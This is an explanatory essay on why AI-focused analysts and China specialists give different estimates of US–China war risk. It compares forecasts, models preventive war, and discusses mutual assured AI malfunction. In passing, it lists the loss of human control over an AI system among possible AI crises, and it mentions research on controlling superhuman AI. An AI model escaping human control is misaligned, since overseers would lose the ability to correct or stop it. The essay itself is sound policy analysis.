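# Why AI-focused analysts and China specialists give different estimates of US–China war risk

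## The two groups of analysts and the terms of their disagreement

The United States and China are military rivals with nuclear weapons and the world's two strongest artificial intelligence (AI) industries. Their most dangerous dispute is over Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and the United States arms. Two groups of analysts write about the chance of war between the United States and China, and they give AI very different weight.

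AI-focused analysts study frontier AI, meaning the most capable current systems, and use its expected progress to predict its effects on world politics. Many warn that the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, could cause a crisis or an attack. China and security specialists study China, Taiwan, military affairs or international relations. Many consider AI a minor factor in the risk of war and focus instead on Taiwan, domestic politics and the military balance.

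### Who the analysts are

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, opens with the claim that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, "will give a decisive economic and military advantage." He later founded an AI-focused investment fund, so he has a financial stake in the technology. The fund managed over $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University.

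Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, once chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could raise the odds of great-power conflict, and describes a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that an international crisis, or something worse, is the likely default outcome of current AI development, in a paper in the volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

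The China specialists include Julian Gewirtz, a historian of modern China who served as senior director for China and Taiwan affairs at the National Security Council under President Biden, according to The Wire China. He was at Columbia University by May 2026, when Schneider and Chow (2026) introduced him in *Macartney to Mar-a-Lago* as a guest to discuss Taiwan and that month's summit. Kyle Chan, a fellow in the Brookings Institution's China center, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI (Chan, 2026).

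James Fearon and Alex Weisiger are political scientists who study war in general rather than China. Fearon, whose paper is in the same volume as Brundage's, disputes the claim that AGI could matter as much as the nuclear revolution did, and cites Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks as examples of people who make it. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) says he cannot speak confidently about how likely AGI is, and asks how it would affect war if it were developed.

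Several institutions belong to both groups. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, jointly commissioned the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Most of the contributors are scholars of international relations, while the initiative's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent funders of work on AI risk. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash, also at RAND, apply ideas from the study of war to a world in which the technologists are right. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, takes AGI seriously but rejects the idea of a single race to reach it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Mitre count at least five separate races, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security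 organizations.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is just as hard to place in either group. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes no position on whether AGI will arrive, but assumes for its analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists. The paper agrees with the China specialists that AGI is not the "North Star" of China's AI community, and with the AI-focused analysts that the race could raise the risk of military conflict.

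Analysts who study the same subject can expect different things of AI, and other writers have grouped them by those expectations. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, distinguishes sprinters, who think AGI is imminent, from marathoners, who expect AI to spread gradually from sector to sector, and skeptics, who compare the boom to the dot-com bubble. He puts Chan and most American China specialists among the marathoners, but he also finds sprinters inside the national security community. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar division, with the labels "mirage", "normal technology" and "autonomous power". Much of the disagreement between AI-focused analysts and China specialists may therefore be about the pace of AI. Some of it is not, because Fearon says his argument does not depend critically on when AGI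 arrives.

### Terms

A system that could draft contracts, repair large computer programs and plan supply routes as well as professionals do would clearly count as AGI, while a program that could only play chess would not, even if it beat every human. Beyond such clear cases, usage varies. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues were free to define the term themselves. Fearon applies it to existing language models as well as superintelligence. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, reserves it for systems that can also improve themselves without human help. Mueller's definition is far more demanding than Fearon's, so a probability estimated for one cannot be applied to the other.

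Analysts with short timelines expect AGI to arrive within a few years. The AI Futures Project writes that the world might reach both AGI and superintelligence "within just a few years." Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. In the same volume, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps assumed it was 15 to 30 years away.

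A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An example would be a missile strike on a rival's data center because the model being trained there might give the rival military superiority in some years. A preemptive attack responds to an attack thought to be imminent, as when a state bombs an airfield where enemy aircraft are loading for a raid. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be lawful, whereas a merely preventive war usually is not. AI writers often blur the distinction. Brundage uses "preemptive war" for military action to keep another state from achieving or deploying a future AI capability, which Mueller would call preventive. Mueller also counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as possible means of preventive attack. A forecast of "preventive attack" may therefore refer to unexplained damage to a server or to a missile strike on the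 American mainland.

A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders think military force has become more likely, whether or not fighting follows. In the standard example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war and then stepped back. Brundage uses the term more broadly. His AI-related security crises include a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people can intervene, a preventive war, a catastrophic biological or cyber attack by a state or a non-state group, and the loss of human control over an AI system. His judgement that crises are likely could prove correct without any confrontation between Washington and Beijing, so it is not an alternative to a specialist's estimate of the chance of war over Taiwan.

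A conditional estimate is the probability of one event given that another happens, such as the chance of a US–China war *if* someone builds AGI by 2030. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two analysts agree that the chance of war is 10% with AGI by 2030 and 2% without it, but one gives AGI by that date an 80% chance and the other gives it 10%. Their overall figures are then

- 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4% for the analyst who expects AGI
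- 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8% for the analyst who does not.

One analyst's estimate is three times the other's, though they agree entirely about China, the United States and how AGI would affect both. Weisiger assumes AGI and asks what would follow. An analyst who expects AGI soon and gives an unconditional warning is answering a different question.

### Three points of dispute

The two groups have disagreed longest about the stakes of AGI. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms on a rival that cannot effectively resist. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets out the premise that matters most for war, which is that China would expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it "near-totally disempowered", either with the Communist Party out of power or with the country no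 longer a great power. On that account, the size of the gap matters, and there is no single point at which the race is won. Fearon answers that nuclear weapons would still protect the state that came second, provided it kept a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Weisiger grants that AGI would bring real military gains but expects opponents to adapt to them, as both sides in Ukraine have adapted to drones. CNAS argues that a government would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence, and might fail.

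Even a correct answer about the stakes would not settle how governments will act, because leaders act on what they believe. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than the true rate of progress or the real consequences. The second dispute is therefore about what Beijing and Washington think AGI is. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, though he names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. China specialists disagree on this question. Johnson (2025), writing in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, argues that the Party-state now sees general intelligence as both attainable and necessary, and is combining the pursuit of AGI with wide adoption. According to Webster, Gewirtz has raised the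 possibility that China is secretly committed to reaching AGI first.

Washington's beliefs are no easier to determine. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats the race as a story that benefits the technology executives who tell it, which leaves open how far officials believe it. Official statements were also still changing in late 2026. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), President Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to do "joint guardrails" for AI, a few days after the Party's theory journal had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

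The third matter is what could trigger a war. Mueller distinguishes two steps that AI-focused writing often treats as one. AI must first give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail, so that they decide force is worth its risks. Brundage thinks both could happen fast, because the strategic situation might change within weeks or months, leaving no time for the habits of restraint that the Cold War powers developed slowly. Mueller replies that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking. They might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and put them to better use. Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long period before AGI when each side has to guess at the other's progress, and she concludes that quick and visible development would be safer.

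Mueller observes that data centers and chip plants could come under fire in a war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI. Brundage treats Taiwan as a flash point that makes an AI race more dangerous. The two groups can agree that AI would play a part in a US–China war and still disagree about whether it would cause one.

### What each group would expect to see

At a CNAS event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the AI race had not already destabilized US–China relations more. He said that if he were Xi and listening to the American labs, he would find even a small American lead nearly intolerable. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025), which reports the exchange, presents his question as a sign that American officials and researchers focus on AGI while Chinese policymakers focus on near-term uses of AI.

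If the AI-focused analysts are right, that calm should not last. Chinese leaders should start describing an American lead as a threat to the state's survival and spend money and scarce chips on catching up. Webster, who does not share the sprinters' view, writes that if it is correct, policymakers should expect Beijing to act aggressively, "even violently." Sabotage of laboratories, threats against data centers or a military alert after the release of a powerful model would all be signs that the view is correct. So would changes in nuclear forces that planners attributed to AI.

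If the China specialists are right instead, confrontations should keep clustering around Taiwan, arms sales, elections and encounters between ships and aircraft. Dramatic advances in AI should have no military consequences, and the two governments should handle their disputes over AI through export controls, industrial policy and diplomacy. Chinese officials should keep rewarding the adoption of AI even as Chinese companies talk more about AGI.

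Much of what has happened fits both accounts. Export controls on advanced chips could reflect fear of a decisive advantage or ordinary rivalry over a valuable industry. Years without a crisis are weak evidence against people who predict trouble only when AGI is close, and a covert Chinese program would be hard to distinguish from no program. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a skeptic, poses narrower questions about China, including whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories think it is feasible and near, and whether investors are funding it. The Federation of American Scientists also asks whether the evidence will arrive early enough for policymakers to change course, a question that matters most for the AI-focused view.

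### What the kinds of evidence can show

Theories of war identify the conditions under which a state would rather fight now than later, but they cannot establish that Washington or Beijing is in those conditions. Analysts can use strategic argument to test a particular claim, such as that AI could find every missile submarine at once, but the result depends on what they assume future AI can do. Fearon compares the loosest versions of these arguments to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, because if AGI can do anything that physics permits, policies cannot be weighed against each other.

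Forecasts express a disagreement in numbers, and forecasters have track records, but two forecasts are comparable only when they address the same question over the same period. Official documents show what a government tells its own officials and the world to do, but they omit secret programs. Surveys of experts show how informed people weigh evidence that can't be counted, though they leave out whatever those people haven't thought about.

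Past crises provide base rates, which measure how often an outcome followed in comparable cases. If leaders considered bombing a rival's nuclear program ten times and did it twice, the base rate is 20%, and the argument is then about whether an AI program is comparable to a nuclear one. Recorded incidents show whether AI has alarmed a government or led it to move its forces. Exercises put people into situations that have not yet occurred, and can expose misunderstandings and options that nobody had considered. However, the players know that their decisions won't kill anyone.

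## What each group has estimated, and for which question

### AI-focused analysts

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a crisis or worse is the likely default outcome. He gives no number or date, although his short timeline suggests that he means the next few years. He thinks governments could still prevent a catastrophe by agreeing on safety standards and checking that everyone follows them, so the default outcome is what he expects if they don't.

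Kokotajlo gave several probabilities in an interview recorded in July 2026, but none for war. According to the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. His team gave a 5–20% chance to something like its "Plan A", a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with such a deal. That figure covers any kind of catastrophe, so it is not a forecast of war. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) lists World War III among five problems with racing to superintelligence but gives no probability for it.

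*Great power conflict*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a "significant chance" of a new great-power war this century. The claim covers more than seventy years and would include a war between the United States and Russia.

The most detailed AI-focused estimate comes from Oscar Delaney of IAPS. He asks whether China would sabotage American AI development to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence alone, and he splits the question into three steps:

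- China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: 70%
- If so, Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months: 60%
- If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. This is the chance that sabotage works and Washington gives way, so it is closer to a forecast of successful deterrence than of war. It is more dangerous if China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. On Delaney's numbers, the probability of that is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%.

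Delaney's 17% covers attacks ranging from cyberattacks on data centers to assassinations of researchers to missile and nuclear strikes, so even this figure is not a probability of war. He thinks the more severe attacks are much less likely. The United States might respond to a cyberattack by moving its AI training into hardened underground sites and continuing it there.

### Security and foreign-policy experts

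Burdette and Demelash studied three scenarios in which AGI might tempt a state to attack. In one version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but higher when a state wanted to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wanted to prevent one. They don't put a number on "low" in their summary. It could mean 1% or 10%, and many people would find a 10% chance of war between nuclear powers alarming.

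Fearon addresses a policy question, whether the prospect of AGI justifies an intensive arms race or preemptive attacks. He argues that it does not, because AGI is not likely enough to produce decisive weapons or overturn the balance of power. A leader could still attack for bad reasons. Fearon says that short timelines could make panicked responses more likely, but he does not estimate their probability.

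The broadest set of expert opinions comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In November 2025, about 620 American officials, academics and foreign-policy experts rated thirty possible conflicts for its *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025). They gave an even chance to a severe crisis over Taiwan in 2026 that would involve the United States and other countries in the region, and rated an armed confrontation with China in the South China Sea unlikely.

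These ratings are rough. Only about 4% of the people who received the survey answered it, and most respondents were probably not China specialists. They chose from three levels of likelihood, with the middle one defined as an even chance, so someone who thought a crisis had a 35% chance may have picked the same level as someone who thought it had a 55% chance. The combined ratings put 28 of the 30 conflicts at the middle level or higher, which, taken literally, means about 14 or more should happen within a year.

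Stares deliberately left out technological trends because he considers them too hard to judge over twelve months, although he writes that they could easily trigger violent conflict. The absence of AGI from the results is therefore not evidence that the respondents dismissed it. They did rate one event involving AI, giving an even chance to a highly disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure in the United States in 2026. Brundage's crises include such attacks, and he and the foreign-policy experts may hardly disagree about them.

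### Forecasting sites

Metaculus is a website that combines its members' probability estimates. Its forecasters may be AI-focused analysts, China specialists or neither. By mid-November 2025, 575 forecasters had answered *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021), and their combined estimate was 15%. The estimates on related questions were 2.5% for active warfare between the two countries before 2027 and 1.5% for nuclear conflict involving any of the United States, China and Taiwan before 2035.

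A smaller group of 60 forecasters also gave 15% for a US–China war before 2050. The same people could consistently give both estimates only if they believed there was no risk of war between 2035 and 2050, so differences of a few percentage points between such questions mean little.

The definition of the event matters much more. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 44.5% chance that armed conflict between the United States and China would kill at least 100 people before 2050. A single clash between warships could kill that many people without leading to a war.

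Other Metaculus questions assume AGI. *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* stood at 10% in December 2024, with a range of 3% to 20%. By November 2025 it was at 8%, according to the list of similar questions shown beside a question by the Metaculus member will_aldred (2024). These estimates aren't directly comparable with the 15% for a US–China war before 2035, because a world war is a larger event and the period depends on when AGI arrives. The lower figures therefore don't show that forecasters expect AGI to reduce the danger. Another question by will_aldred had a 30% estimate that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. Forecasters apparently think AGI could transform military power without causing a world war.

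*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds from the prediction market Manifold, which put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at about 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. These are not probabilities of a US–China war either, because the United States might stay out. The essay disclaims expertise on China, but objects that most AI forecasts assume any conflict over Taiwan would be largely about AI. In one scenario, China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI. Forecasts that assume this leave out the wars that China specialists worry about most.

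### The estimates side by side

| Author | Date | Event | Condition | Time span | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues | September 2025 | International crisis "or worse" | Current approaches to AI continue | Open | "Likely the default outcome" |
| Delaney, IAPS | Undated | Chinese sabotage delays American AI and Washington backs down | The United States would otherwise reach superintelligence alone | Open | About 25% |
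| 80,000 Hours | Undated | New great-power war | None | This century | "Significant chance" |
| Burdette and Demelash | Undated | War over AGI | AGI would radically change the balance of power | Open | "Low" in absolute terms |
| Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues | September 2025 | AGI produces decisive weapons or overturns the balance of power | AGI arrives | Open | "Not likely enough" to justify preemptive attack |
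| Stares | November 2025 | Severe Taiwan crisis involving the United States | None | 2026 | "Even chance" |
| MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | November 2025 | US–China war | None | Before 2035 | 15% |
| Metaculus forecasters, beside a question by will_aldred | November 2025 | World War III | AGI arrives | Until five years after AGI | 8% |
| Manifold, in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Undated | Chinese invasion of Taiwan | None | Before 2030 | About 37% |

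Five of the nine judgements are given in words rather than numbers, and only Stares defines the words. By his definitions, 15% and 25% are both closer to "low" than to "moderate", so an analyst who calls war unlikely and a forecaster who gives it 15% may hold the same opinion. None of the percentages comes from a China specialist, though separate surveys have polled Taiwan experts. Of the nine judgements, only Metaculus's 15% is specifically a probability of war between the United States and China.

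The first three judgements are from AI-focused writers and the other six are from security experts and forecasters, so there are eighteen ways to pair one from each group. In eight of these pairs, the AI-focused judgement is about a crisis or an act of sabotage, while the other is about a war or an invasion. Only four pairs are about the same broad kind of event, and even those differ in their conditions or time spans.

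Estimates for 2026 vary with the question asked. Stares's respondents gave a severe Taiwan crisis an even chance. Improve the News' *Metaculus* page reports a Metaculus estimate of 10% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan or a blockade during the year. The estimate for active US–China warfare before 2027 was 2.5%. If every such war began with a severe Taiwan crisis, the 50% and 2.5% figures would be consistent with about one crisis in twenty leading to war. A person could believe all three estimates and sound alarmed or calm depending on which one was quoted.

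### Three analysts with invented numbers

Even when analysts estimate the chance of the same event over the same period, a single total doesn't include their reasons. In this example, which uses invented numbers, three analysts estimate the chance of a US–China war by 2035, and each considers whether both governments will see AGI as imminent by then.

| Analyst | Chance that both governments see AGI as imminent | War risk if they do | War risk if they don't | Total |
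|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 5% | 6% |
| C | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5.7% |

Each total is the war risk without the condition, plus the chance of the condition multiplied by the extra risk it brings:

- A: 5% + 0.7 × 10% = 12%
- B: 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 6%
- C: 5% + 0.7 × 1% = 5.7%.

B and C estimate nearly the same total risk, but for different reasons. B thinks it would be very dangerous for both governments to see AGI as imminent, but doubts that they will. C expects that they will, but thinks this would add little danger.

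If Washington and Beijing both announced that AGI was about to arrive, B's estimate would rise from 6% to 15%, the same as A's, while C's would rise only from 5.7% to 6%. B therefore has much more reason than C to watch closely for changes in official thinking about AGI.

Agreement with A's total can be just as misleading. A fourth analyst who put the risk of war over Taiwan at 12%, regardless of what happened in AI, would have the same total as A but want quite different policies.

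AI also may not be the cause of the gap between 15% and 5%. Governments might start to take AGI seriously because relations had already collapsed. Similarly, the essay that cites the Manifold odds suggests that American or Chinese leaders might start to take AGI seriously during a war over Taiwan. War and fear of AGI would then be correlated even though the war came first.

### What accounts for the gap

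Much of the visible gap between the two groups arises because they estimate the probability of different events. On Metaculus, lowering the threshold from a war to a conflict with 100 deaths roughly triples the estimate for the period before 2050. For 2026, the estimate for active US–China warfare is about one-twentieth of the estimate for a Taiwan crisis. Analysts A and B disagree enormously about whether governments will take AGI seriously, yet their total risk estimates differ only by a factor of two. That factor would be larger if AGI added more to the risk of war, but published estimates vary at least as much with the choice of event.

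This alone may explain why Brundage differs from Burdette and Demelash. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Brundage gave a US–China crisis a 60% chance and thought such a crisis had a 5% chance of leading to war. His probability of war would be 3%, which Burdette and Demelash could reasonably call low.

Some of the disagreement is about AI's effect on war. Burdette and Demelash grant that AGI would transform the balance of power and still find war unlikely, so a belief in long timelines cannot explain their conclusion. It cannot explain Fearon's either, since his argument does not depend on when AGI arrives. Both positions are closer to C's than to B's. Fearon's is the clearer case of disagreement, because he rejects the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner and others predict.

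The part of the difference in estimates that is due to timelines is the hardest to isolate. Brundage's and Kreps's dates for AGI are more than a decade apart, so they would give nearly opposite answers about whether it will arrive by 2035. But Kreps fears the wait for AGI more than its arrival, so she could see a later date as meaning a longer period of risk. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, which puts him closer to B, but we can't tell from this how much he thinks the risk of war would rise if they changed their minds.

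To separate views on AGI timelines from views on how AGI affects the risk of war, an analyst would have to give three probabilities: that governments come to see AGI as imminent, that a specified kind of war starts by a given date if they do, and that the same war starts by the same date if they don't. None of the nine judgements includes all three. Delaney comes closest, but his chain of probabilities ends at whether the United States decides to back down and doesn't extend to war.

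## Theory of preventive war applied to AGI

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is private information. Each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has reason to exaggerate them. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now.

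Suppose two states dispute territory and trade worth 1 unit a year. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today and taking everything, and the war would cost it 0.2 units a year. Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 units a year to it, so it would accept any peaceful share larger than that. If its rival faces the same cost, any split that gives the declining state between 0.4 and 0.8 units is better for both sides than war.

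Now suppose the declining state's chance of victory will fall to 30% next year. From then on, the rival needs to offer it only 0.1, because the declining state could expect no more from a war. The rival could promise today to keep offering 0.4, but nothing would force it to keep the promise. The most the rival can do is concede everything this year, while it is still weak. If even that isn't enough, the declining state attacks.

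In symbols, p is the declining state's chance of winning now and p′ its chance later. The cost of war per year is c, as a share of what is in dispute, and δ is the weight that leaders put on next year relative to this year. As yearly averages:

- Fighting now is worth p − c.
- Peace is worth at most (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c), which is everything this year and the rival's minimum offer afterwards.
- The declining state prefers war when p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

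Fearon's condition is equivalent, although he counts the cost of war once instead of every year and writes the probabilities from the rising state's side. With δ at 0.9, a cost of 0.2 a year equals a one-time loss of two years of the disputed benefits.

### A worked example

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.6, p′ = 0.3 and c = 0.2, the left side is 0.6 − 0.27 = 0.33 and the right side is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, so the declining state prefers war. Raising c to 5 to represent nuclear retaliation increases the right side to 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the declining state then prefers peace, even though it expects the same loss of power.

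The formula exaggerates the appeal of war when c is larger than p′, because it then implies that the stronger rival can push the declining state's share below zero. In a territorial dispute, nobody can take more than all the territory. If the share can't fall below zero, war stops being worthwhile in this example when c reaches 0.5 rather than 2.3, so even a non-nuclear war could be a bad choice.

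An AI-focused analyst could answer that the floor is unrealistic. Under IAPS's premise that American superintelligence would disempower China, China's leaders could lose far more than what the two countries now dispute. The worse they expect this peacetime defeat to be, the greater the wartime losses they would accept to avoid it.

Leaders would also have to act before they knew whether the balance of power would shift. Suppose they assign a probability of q to the fall from 60% to 30% and otherwise expect no change. The left side becomes 0.06 + 0.27q, which exceeds 0.12 when q is above about 22%. At a cost of 0.2, war can therefore look attractive to a leader who thinks AGI will probably not transform the balance of power.

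The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the same fall takes five years, at six percentage points a year, the left side in the first year is 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.114, just under the threshold, and it gets smaller each later year. The rival can then offer enough each year to prevent an attack. Powell (2006) found that the different commitment problems Fearon described, including those behind preventive war and preemptive attack, share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. If AGI took a decade to spread through an army and an economy, it could change the balance of power greatly without giving anyone a reason to attack in a particular year.

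*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. Fearon agrees with the essay about the logic of preventive war but doesn't accept its conclusion, because he thinks nuclear weapons would keep p′ from falling very far.

### What the example leaves out

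The war in the example settles the dispute permanently, but a strike on data centers might not. It might destroy computers and leave the researchers, their methods and copies of the models, so the victim could rebuild. The attacker would then have suffered losses and would still face the decline it feared, against an enemy that was now angry about the attack.

The example also assumes that both governments know their current and future strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. A government could attack a program that would have failed, or overlook one that was close to success. Each side could also enter a war expecting to win.

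Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power for doing something apparently harmless. The Chinese Party journal's warning in November 2026 weakens the first reason. Rendall and colleagues think the other two might not hold if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders might then risk nuclear war, as President Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

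In Fearon's model, the rising state cannot bind itself, and some recent work examines whether the United States could find a way to do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain Washington would gain a decisive advantage and use it. A rival with doubts would be easier to reassure, because restraint would only have to keep its fear below the level at which it would attack. In the paper's worked example, that could mean lowering the rival's estimate of the probability of a harmful shift from 30% to 20%. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could also help by allowing states to make binding commitments. That would come too late to prevent an attack made while AGI was still in development.

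### Who would attack, and under what conditions

Burdette and Demelash's study of preventive attack uses four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in full in *Import AI 430*: the expected shift in power, how well the different kinds of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Fearon's condition already includes the shift and the cost. The other two variables relax assumptions of his model, in which war always settles the dispute and the rising state always exploits its new strength. Leaders who expected a stronger China or United States to leave them alone would have no reason to attack, however large the shift.

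Burdette and Demelash argue that the danger is greatest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the change to be quick and the first state's lead to last. Leaders must also believe that force can prevent this outcome without causing an equally ruinous general war. These conditions must all hold at the same time, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash rate the probability of war as low.

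Fearon's model may explain their other finding, that an attack is likelier to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI might have a 90% chance of winning a war and expect this to fall to 50% when its rival catches up. A state whose rival is about to get AGI might have a 50% chance and expect this to fall to 10%. Both would lose 40 percentage points, but with δ at 0.9 and no share below zero, the state with the monopoly would accept a war costing up to 0.8 a year, while the state that is behind would accept only 0.4. The monopolist has more to gain from a war today because it would probably win.

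The monopolist would also know that AGI was possible and what it could do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a prediction. If the United States reached AGI first, this reasoning would make Washington the more likely attacker, though most AI-focused writing is about the risk of an attack by Beijing. If spies could end the monopoly, both sides would have less reason to go to war. The United States would also gain little from destroying Chinese computers if the methods had already spread.

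Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that if attacks become more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, people who work on AI policy could raise the risk of war by explaining the technology to governments. He doesn't resolve the problem. Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less useful by spreading AI development across many protected data centers, so that no single strike could stop it.

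### Motives and deterrence

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues starts from his two conditions for war, a motive to use force and a failure of deterrence. Besides fear of decline, he mentions hubris, a feeling of invincibility, hatred and confusion as possible motives. He, Burdette and two RAND colleagues examined such routes to war in a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

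Most discussions of AI and war focus on the motive for war, so Mueller focuses on deterrence, and finds its record reassuring. Rival states and hostile leaders have always been common, yet wars between states have been rare for eighty years. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. But desperation can override deterrence, as it did in 1941, when Japan attacked the United States because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI would make the same judgment.

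Because so much depends on belief, he advises the American government not to oversell AGI's military potential while it leads the race. He admits that the government may not have much influence, because AI companies are louder and have good reasons to make large claims to investors. A forecast of decisive advantage could therefore increase the risk of war even if it was wrong.

Mueller thinks great-power wars are the easiest to deter because everyone can see what they would cost. Sabotage is harder to deter. A cyberattack on a laboratory may be cheap, and if the victim can't tell who did it, it can't credibly threaten to retaliate. He proposes three kinds of response:

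- protecting AI facilities so that attacks fail
- threatening to punish attackers
- reassuring rivals so that they see less need to attack.

He sees most protective measures as harmless to rivals, but the three can conflict. A government that shares its technology to calm a rival may also help that rival attack, and the forces the government needs for retaliation may look like preparations for a first strike.

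### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of preventive attack to create stability. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centers and power plants. In terms of Fearon's model, the rising state stops rising because it believes the declining state would rather attack than fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat is credible because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

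Critics doubt that a state could deter or stop a rival's AGI program. Delaney put the chance of successful Chinese deterrence at only about 25%. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a program, and missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a bid for AI dominance may look just like the development of a better commercial product. Each government would have to guess what the other would tolerate. If Washington thought a training run was safe and Beijing thought it was the start of a takeover, MAIM would lead to the attack it was meant to prevent.

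Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examined the MAIM proposal soon after it appeared. Mueller later cited their commentary when he wrote that a state losing the race might happily accept damage to both sides' AI programs, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. That willingness would support MAIM in one respect, by making the losing state's threat of sabotage more credible. But the leading state could then not deter sabotage merely by threatening to retaliate in kind.

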